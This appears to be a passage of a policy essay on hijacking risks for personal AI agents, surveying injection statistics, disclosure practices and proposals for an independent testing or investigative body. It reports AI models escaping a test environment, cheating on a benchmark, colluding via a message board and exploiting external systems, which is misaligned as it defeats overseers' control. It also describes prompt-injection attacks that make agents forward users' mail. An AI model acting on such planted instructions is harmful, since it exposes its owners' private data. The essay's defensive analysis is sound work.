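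Google's search of the same archive found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts to steal data, mostly crude. Cases it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no starting number, so the increase could be 32 cases or 3,200. Google sells AI models and security services, so it has reasons both to reassure customers and to worry them. It also found that attackers hadn't yet widely used published data-theft techniques, which is more informative than the percentage.

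A second company, Forcepoint, also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tooling (Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95% of their cases. Organised tooling could explain that, but so could thousands of site owners copying the same joke or anti-bot text.

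Check Point's figures are much more alarming. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) puts long malicious payloads at close to 1% of "observed prompts" in May, about five times the March rate. The company sells protection against such attacks, and the prompts it counted are presumably those its products inspect for companies. The report treats length as a sign that a payload arrived in outside content, but length doesn't prove that. A detection can also be a false alarm or a customer's own security test, and a detected payload hasn't necessarily hijacked anything.

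Maria's estimated risk depends heavily on which denominator is used. Suppose her agent reads 100 items a day. At one in 124,000, it would encounter a planted instruction about once every three and a half years, and that would probably be a prank. At 1%, it would encounter 365 a year. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, her yearly risk would be 31%, far above the 2.5% at which her agent stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Neither rate is a good estimate for her, because the archive omits all private mail and most social media, and company traffic probably includes much that no consumer's agent would see.

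### Attacks that use AI

Many alarming statistics about "AI attacks" concern criminals who use AI against ordinary targets. Most of Check Point's report covers such cases, including a break-in at several Mexican government agencies in which AI carried out some of the steps. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on investigations and on monitoring of more than 625,000 customer organisations, and its main finding is that AI lets attackers and defenders work faster. The official warnings of autumn 2026 were mostly about the same trend.

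Such attacks could reach Maria whether or not she has an agent, so they can't be counted as harm from having one. They do affect her indirectly, since AI makes it cheaper to write thousands of different emails to agents. Criminals can also now use the popularity of agents as bait. Between 2 and 10 February 2026, fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub delivered information-stealing malware to people who wanted an agent but didn't yet have one (Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!*).

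### Overstated or unreported?

The small number of confirmed hijackings may mean that the danger is overstated. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on mail assistants since 2024, and millions of people have set up Muse, but widespread theft from accounts has not followed. Criminals also have easier methods, such as the stealer malware hidden in a game script that got attackers into Vercel without their having to manipulate a model. This would explain why hijacking is rare today, but thieves may turn to agents as the easier methods stop working.

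The other explanation is that hijackings happen and nobody recognises them, because a hijacked agent's actions look authorised in the log. Even plain token theft took time to become public. Salesloft's tokens had been stolen at least seven weeks before the company announced a "security issue" on 20 August 2025. It asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the theft, which Google disclosed six days later (Krebs on Security (2025)). Those victims were companies, and many had security staff, which Maria doesn't.

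Thieves who steal from companies also tend to publicize their thefts. Someone offered Vercel's data for sale the day Vercel announced the breach, and an extortion group claimed responsibility for the attack on Klue. But a fraudster who reads Maria's mail to learn when she is away has good reason to keep it secret.

The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread theft of money through agents, but very weak evidence against widespread theft of mail. Suppose one in 100 victims of a fraudulent agent purchase makes it public, but only one in 10,000 victims of a mail leak discovers it and makes it public (both rates are invented). If no case of either kind had become public, the 95% upper limits would be about 300 fraudulent purchases and 30,000 leaks.

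### Data that would decide

Operators hold some of the missing evidence. When they fix a serious flaw, they could search their logs for earlier attacks that used it and publish what they found, including how far back the logs go. Meta could do this for the flaws that NebuSec reported. Operators could also publish the number of confirmed hijackings per million active agents and the number of suspected cases they investigated, because a low rate may only mean that a company investigated few cases.

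To measure financial harm, banks could mark purchases made by agents and compare their dispute rate with the rate for similar purchases that people made themselves. Mail providers could count how many messages per million delivered carry instructions for agents, which would replace the guesses about how many attacks Maria faces.

Leaked mail is harder to measure, but decoys could reveal some of it. Researchers could place a unique fake login in each of 200,000 volunteers' mailboxes, half of them connected to an agent, and watch for anyone who tried to use one. The half without agents would show how often thieves get into mailboxes by other means. Assigning agents at random would make the comparison fairer, since people who adopt agents early may also take other risks. If nobody used a decoy from the agent group in a year, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate of thefts in which the thief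 tries the login would be 3 per 100,000 mailboxes. If the rate were clearly higher among agent users but operators received few matching reports, that would be strong evidence that hijackings go unnoticed.

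## Who should keep watch? The proposal for an independent body

The companies that run personal agents hold most of the missing evidence about hijackings, and outsiders can rarely make them search for or publish it. Several researchers, companies and advocacy groups therefore want an organisation other than the operator to collect reports, test agents or investigate incidents. Together, these jobs amount to continuous threat analysis, the repeated study of how attackers can reach a product already in use.

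### One flaw, six tasks

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain kind of calendar invitation makes Maria's agent forward her mail. A body that did all the work of continuous threat analysis would handle the discovery like this:

1. It receives the report, records the date and keeps asking until somebody deals with it. Anthropic closed Manifold's report about its Chrome extension as a duplicate in May, and the flaw was still there in July.
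2. It reproduces the attack on a fake account with marked secrets, as red teams do, to find out whether the report is true and which settings matter.
3. It warns other operators whose agents use the same model, calendar connector or other component.
4. It retests the agent after the repair, and again whenever the model or the product changes.
5. Once users are safe, it publishes the result in a form that lets people compare agents, without the text that worked.
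6. If criminals used the invitation first, it finds out from the operator's records how many owners they reached and why the defences failed.

Good operators already do most of this for their own products. The third task is the hardest for a single operator, because it requires knowing what software everyone else's agents use. OpenAI recommends that companies keep a bill of materials for each agent, listing the software behind it. If operators had filed these lists with one body, that body could have looked up who depended on KVM when the 16-year-old flaw in it came to light in July.

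A weakness in a model is harder to trace than a flaw in ordinary software, which usually affects certain versions and can be removed with a patch. A planted instruction might work on one agent, fail on another that uses the same model with different rules, and start working on the second agent after an update. The body would have to test the instruction on each agent.

### Why one test goes out of date

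A test before release covers one model with one set of tools against the attacks known at the time. By PromptArmor's count, 37% of connectors changed within six weeks. If Maria's agent uses five typical connectors that change independently, the chance that all five are unchanged after six weeks is 0.63<sup>5</sup>, or about 10%. Many of those changes will be harmless, but by then her agent usually differs from the version that was tested.

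The model changes too, and not always for the better. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to hijack than Opus 4.7. Attackers also learn. The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had good results at first, but the same defences did badly once the attacks improved.

OpenAI advises companies to write down in advance what will trigger a new review of an agent. For a personal agent, reasonable triggers would be a new model, a tool that can send or delete something, a looser approval rule, a flaw in a shared component, and a published attack on a similar product. Much of the retesting could be automatic. Detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would take about 3,000 independent attempts on each version, and a program can make those cheaply. Human testers could concentrate on major releases.

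The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing. A new independent body would have to spend its first year or so building these, and then keep replacing the ones that developers had learnt to pass.

### SEV-2 or SEV-3?

None of this has to be independent. The argument for independence starts from the fact that operators grade their own faults.

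In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported on the Muse flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2. 格隆汇's *AI安全漏洞潮蔓延* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports that a Meta spokesperson said the company had since lowered the rating to SEV-3. The attack worked only if the user clicked "Allow" in a security prompt after asking Muse to summarise something or following a malicious link. The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) gives a similar explanation in English and adds that Meta made the warning more prominent.

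Meta's reasoning is normal in the security industry. On CVSS, the usual ten-point scale for severity, a flaw that exposes all of a user's data over the internet scores 7.5 ("high") if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 6.5 ("medium") if the victim has to click. Lowering the rating by one level is therefore not a sign of bad faith.

But requiring a click protects Maria only if she would refuse a harmful request. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 55% of harmful requests when they saw an ordinary prompt. If Muse users did the same, a malicious page that reached 1,000 of them would get into about 550 machines. Meta decided to improve the warning, which suggests that it didn't think the old one was good enough.

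An outside reviewer would want to know how often people click "Allow" on that prompt, whether an attacker could avoid triggering it, and whether the logs show that anyone used the flaw before the researcher reported it. Meta can probably answer all three, and the answers might well justify SEV-3. The public can't check those answers or easily tell what the grade means. Reuters calls SEV-2 the third-highest of five levels, while 格隆汇 calls it the second-highest.

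Outside severity ratings sometimes differ from the company's, and they are not always higher. The US government's database, for example, rated EchoLeak as less severe than Microsoft did.

### What else an outsider could add

A launch date can also influence security work. Koebler's anonymous source at Meta felt that the company had asked security teams for quick fixes that wouldn't delay Muse. An outside tester doesn't lose customers when a launch is delayed. It could be useful without the power to stop the launch, because a company that knows a critical report will appear in three weeks has a reason to wait.

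Users also have no way to choose the safer agent. The hijacking rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish can't be compared with each other or with Meta's report on its model. If one tester ran the same attacks on Muse, Dots and a standard OpenClaw installation in the same month, Maria could at least see any large difference between them.

An attack spread across several products is hard for any single operator to recognise. Suppose a fraudster sends the same email to 20,000 owners of each of five agents, and it hijacks one agent in 10,000. Each operator has two victims, who may not complain and whose cases may look like unrelated mistakes. Someone who could see all ten cases together would have a much better chance of noticing that they started with the same email.

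### Access and speed

Critics of an outside body point out that operators know their own code, can search their own logs and can repair a cloud service overnight. Meta fixed the flaw in Muse's Mac app within a day of Wardle's publication. An outsider who had to request documents and write a report would have been too slow.

That is a good reason to leave repairs to operators, but a weaker one against outside testing. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT's agent with OpenAI's consent. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI's staff then combined them with a hijacking of the model, in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack would have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI wrote that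 it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The outside testers were quick enough in this case, and they found a danger that wasn't apparent from either flaw alone.

Access to logs is a harder problem, because an agent's logs contain its owner's private mail. The independent body would be set up to protect that mail, so it shouldn't begin by reading it. The operator could run the searches on its own machines while an investigator checks the method and a small sample of logs from owners who consent. The investigator would still have to trust the operator to some extent, but much less than the public does now.

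Outside testers can cause harm as well. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the testing company Irregular had mistakenly given one of Meta's models access to the internet, and that the model exploited a security flaw. The model made changes in another company's systems, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). Companies have made similar mistakes in their own tests, so the incident counts against careless testing more than against outside testers. A body that attacked agents every week would still need containment at least as good as the operators'.

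### A store of unrepaired flaws

A central collection of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that someone had broken into a privileged account on its bug tracker and read roughly 185 private reports. The intruder seems to have used at least one of them to attack Firefox users.

In a 2023 open letter, security experts made the same objection to the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act. They warned that its reporting rules would give dozens of government agencies access to a running list of software with unpatched flaws, and that some of those agencies might want to use the list for spying.

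I find this the most convincing objection to a body that collects everything. Collecting less would reduce the problem, though not remove it. The body could keep only the product, the component, the date and a contact person, leave the working attack with the finder and the operator, and delete test material once the repair holds. Keeping the body separate from any agency that conducts espionage would also help, since researchers are unlikely to send their best findings to an organization that may prefer the flaws unrepaired. But warning everyone who shares a component still means telling more people about a flaw before they have all fixed it, and each additional person makes a leak more likely.

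### Rules, capture and the arrangements that already work

Industry groups worry that an independent body will become a regulator whose rules are outdated for current agents. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued against prescriptive rules when CAISI asked for advice on agent security. Slides from a NIST workshop on AI incidents list some ways reporting rules go wrong. Deadlines can be too short for thorough analysis, and lawmakers may assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

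These warnings about rules are sensible, but most of the six tasks don't require rules. A body that tests and publishes can change its methods every month without asking a legislature. It would need fixed rules mainly to get information from operators after a serious incident.

I think the body is more likely to be captured by the companies it tests than to become obsolete. Most people who can hijack a current agent work for the big AI companies or for firms those companies pay, or hope to. A small body that relied on operators for access and donations would find it awkward to publish a bad result. Public money, limits on staff moving straight to a company the body has tested, and a rule that it publishes every result would make capture less likely, but none of them would guarantee that the body stays critical for ten years.

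Finally, bounties and private sharing may already do enough. The record for Muse partly supports this. Wardle, NebuSec, Claroc and a bounty researcher all found serious faults within about ten weeks of the launch. Meta acted on Wardle's and Claroc's findings within two weeks. A new body with 20 staff might not have found any of these faults sooner.

The case for a new body rests much more on following up on flaws than on finding them. Meta's bounty pays for flaws in Meta's products, and Meta decides how much each is worth. It gives nobody a reason to try the same attack on Dots, check a year later that the repair still works, or search old logs for victims.

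### Who does which part today

| Body or law | What it does about agents | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests with willing companies, research, guidance | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and safeguards, publishes research | Nothing |
| Joint guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies | Advises organisations that use agents | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, including incident reports for the most capable | Information, access to models, limits on sale, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
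| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makes manufacturers report flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents | A first report within 24 hours, since 11 September 2026 |
| CVE system | Gives publicly known flaws a shared number | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Lets member companies share threats and weaknesses in private | Whatever its members have agreed to |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Nothing |

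CAISI is part of NIST and is the government's main contact for companies interested in joint testing of AI systems, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back their adoption. Commenters saw roles for government that included giving practical guidance, helping with information sharing and promoting standards, all of which involve far less authority than an inspector with legal powers would have.

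The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that, in comments to NIST, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on CVE, and Google asked for benchmarks made for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing US government definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. An organisation that counts only unauthorised access as an incident will miss confused-deputy attacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed a technical system for overseeing agents as they run, intervening, and reporting incidents.

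Britain's AI Security Institute has a larger budget than most testers, about £66 million a year, and has worked on agent hijacking with CAISI and Gray Swan. Like CAISI, it depends on companies to grant early access to their models, and they can refuse.

The Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is the closest thing to a common official position. Six agencies from Australia, the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand wrote it, and it includes sections on sharing threat intelligence and developing tests for agents. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and keep reassessing agents as threats change, as quoted in Biometric Update. The guidance is intended for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, not for individual users like Maria.

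### What European law covers

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Those rules concern the model, but many flaws in personal agents are in connectors, browsers and approval prompts. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines by results such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A leak from thousands of mailboxes might count as a breach of those laws, but it is doubtful that one stolen set of tax letters would.

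The Cyber Resilience Act fits personal agents better, because it covers software products, including cloud services a product needs to work. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has to send a first warning within 24 hours and more details within 72. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

The reporting duty applies only when somebody is exploiting the flaw. NebuSec's attack on Muse was a laboratory demonstration, so it wouldn't have triggered a report even if Meta had been selling Muse in Europe. An operator that never searches its logs may never learn that a flaw is being exploited. The duty is more relevant to OpenAI, which opened Dots to Europe in December.

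### The voluntary systems

CVE numbers let thousands of organisations be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Hundreds of bodies can assign them, and many are vendors that number flaws in their own products. The system doesn't test anything, and it is an awkward fit for attacks that work only some of the time, such as an email that hijacks a model nine times in ten. It also depends on a US government contract that came within a day of lapsing in April 2025 before officials extended it.

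The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members, which include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This agreement is the closest thing to a warning system for operators that use the same component. But outsiders, including OpenClaw's users, can't see what members share.

The Paris Call might have filled part of the gap. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. But according to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines, and Meta, Google and the United States didn't sign. The companies that didn't sign include the maker of the agent with the most public security trouble.

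Together, these arrangements cover the first two tasks fairly well and parts of the others. No organisation retests the main personal agents after each change and publishes comparable results. Nobody keeps a list of which agents share which components and warns every operator on it. Police, courts and data protection authorities can demand an operator's records, but they do so to decide whether someone broke the law. No one has the job of explaining a hijacking so that other operators can prevent the next one.

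### A clearing house for reports

The least ambitious version of an independent body is an office that receives reports and passes them on. Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues propose three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a coordination centre that sends each report to everyone it affects. They argue that many flaws carry over from one company's model to another's, so telling a single company isn't enough.

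Ordinary software has had something similar since 1988, when the US government funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University after a worm spread across the early internet. The centre has no power over vendors, but it normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. That deadline pushes vendors to fix flaws, much as a legal order would. A fixed deadline would be riskier for agents, because fixing a weakness in a model may require retraining, and a published description might help attackers before any repair was possible.

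### A testing laboratory

A laboratory could test agents the way crash-test organisations test cars. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, generally buys its cars from dealers so that manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. A laboratory for agents could open ordinary accounts, connect them to fake mailboxes and repeat its tests after each update. It would need little from operators beyond a promise not to sue it or close its accounts.

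This would give Maria the comparison she lacks. It would also tempt operators to train against the laboratory's attacks, so the laboratory would have to keep some of them secret and change them often. The laboratory also couldn't use an ordinary account to examine Sentinel's code or the isolation between users, where the worst flaws may be.

### An investigator hired for one incident

A company can also bring in an outsider after something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI's researchers later found that the models had used an internal message board to help each other, according to Fortune.

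Those findings came from the company whose models had done it. An outside evaluator with access to the same logs and staff, such as the non-profit METR, might be able to check them within weeks. The incident involved a company's test models, not anyone's personal assistant, but an outside investigation would also suit a mass hijacking of assistants. But a hired investigator can't demand records. A company can decline to invite one, limit the questions or choose a friendlier investigator, and the companies most in need of investigation have the most reason to do so.

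### A public board

The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate air accidents without being invited, and it can subpoena witnesses and records. It can't fine anyone or make rules, and courts may not use its conclusions about the cause of an accident in a suit for damages. This lets companies cooperate with less fear that its report will lose them a lawsuit. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1974, partly because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator.

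The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022, was a weaker version for computer security. Its members came from government and industry, and it couldn't subpoena anyone. It still achieved a good deal. After Chinese hackers read officials' email hosted by Microsoft in 2023, the company published an explanation of how they had probably obtained a crucial signing key. Microsoft later realised it had no evidence for this, but corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

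In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese hacks of telephone companies. The board had been created by executive order, and no statute protected it. A board for AI agents would be more likely to last if it followed the aviation model, although that requires a legislature to act.

### What each form would need

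The costs below assume $300,000 a year for each skilled employee and invented staff numbers, so they show only the rough scale.

| Form | Access | Money | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house | A contact at every operator; lists of shared components | 15 staff, $4.5 million a year | Legal protection for researchers; the right to publish after a deadline |
| Testing laboratory | Ordinary accounts; notice of updates | 40 staff, $12 million a year, plus computing | Freedom to test and publish without the operator's consent |
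| Hired investigator | Logs and staff, by contract | 5 people for two months, $250,000 per incident | A contract that lets it publish without the company's approval |
| Public board | Logs, staff and code, by law | 25 staff, $7.5 million a year | Subpoenas; a duty on operators to report incidents and keep logs |

Even the laboratory would cost only about $1.20 a year for each of the 10 million people who set up Muse in its first six weeks, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A clearing house and a laboratory could start without any new law if a few governments or foundations paid for them and operators agreed not to sue. Even if Meta declined to cooperate with either, the laboratory could still open an account and test Muse.

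The board would take longest to create and would have the least to do at first, since the public record contains hardly any confirmed hijackings of personal agents. It would also need a rule for when to investigate, because a leaked mailbox, unlike a plane crash, leaves no visible damage. A workable rule might be to investigate any attack that spreads from one user's machine to another's or reaches more than 1,000 owners. Operators would have to be required to keep logs well before the first investigation, because the board can't subpoena records that have already been deleted.
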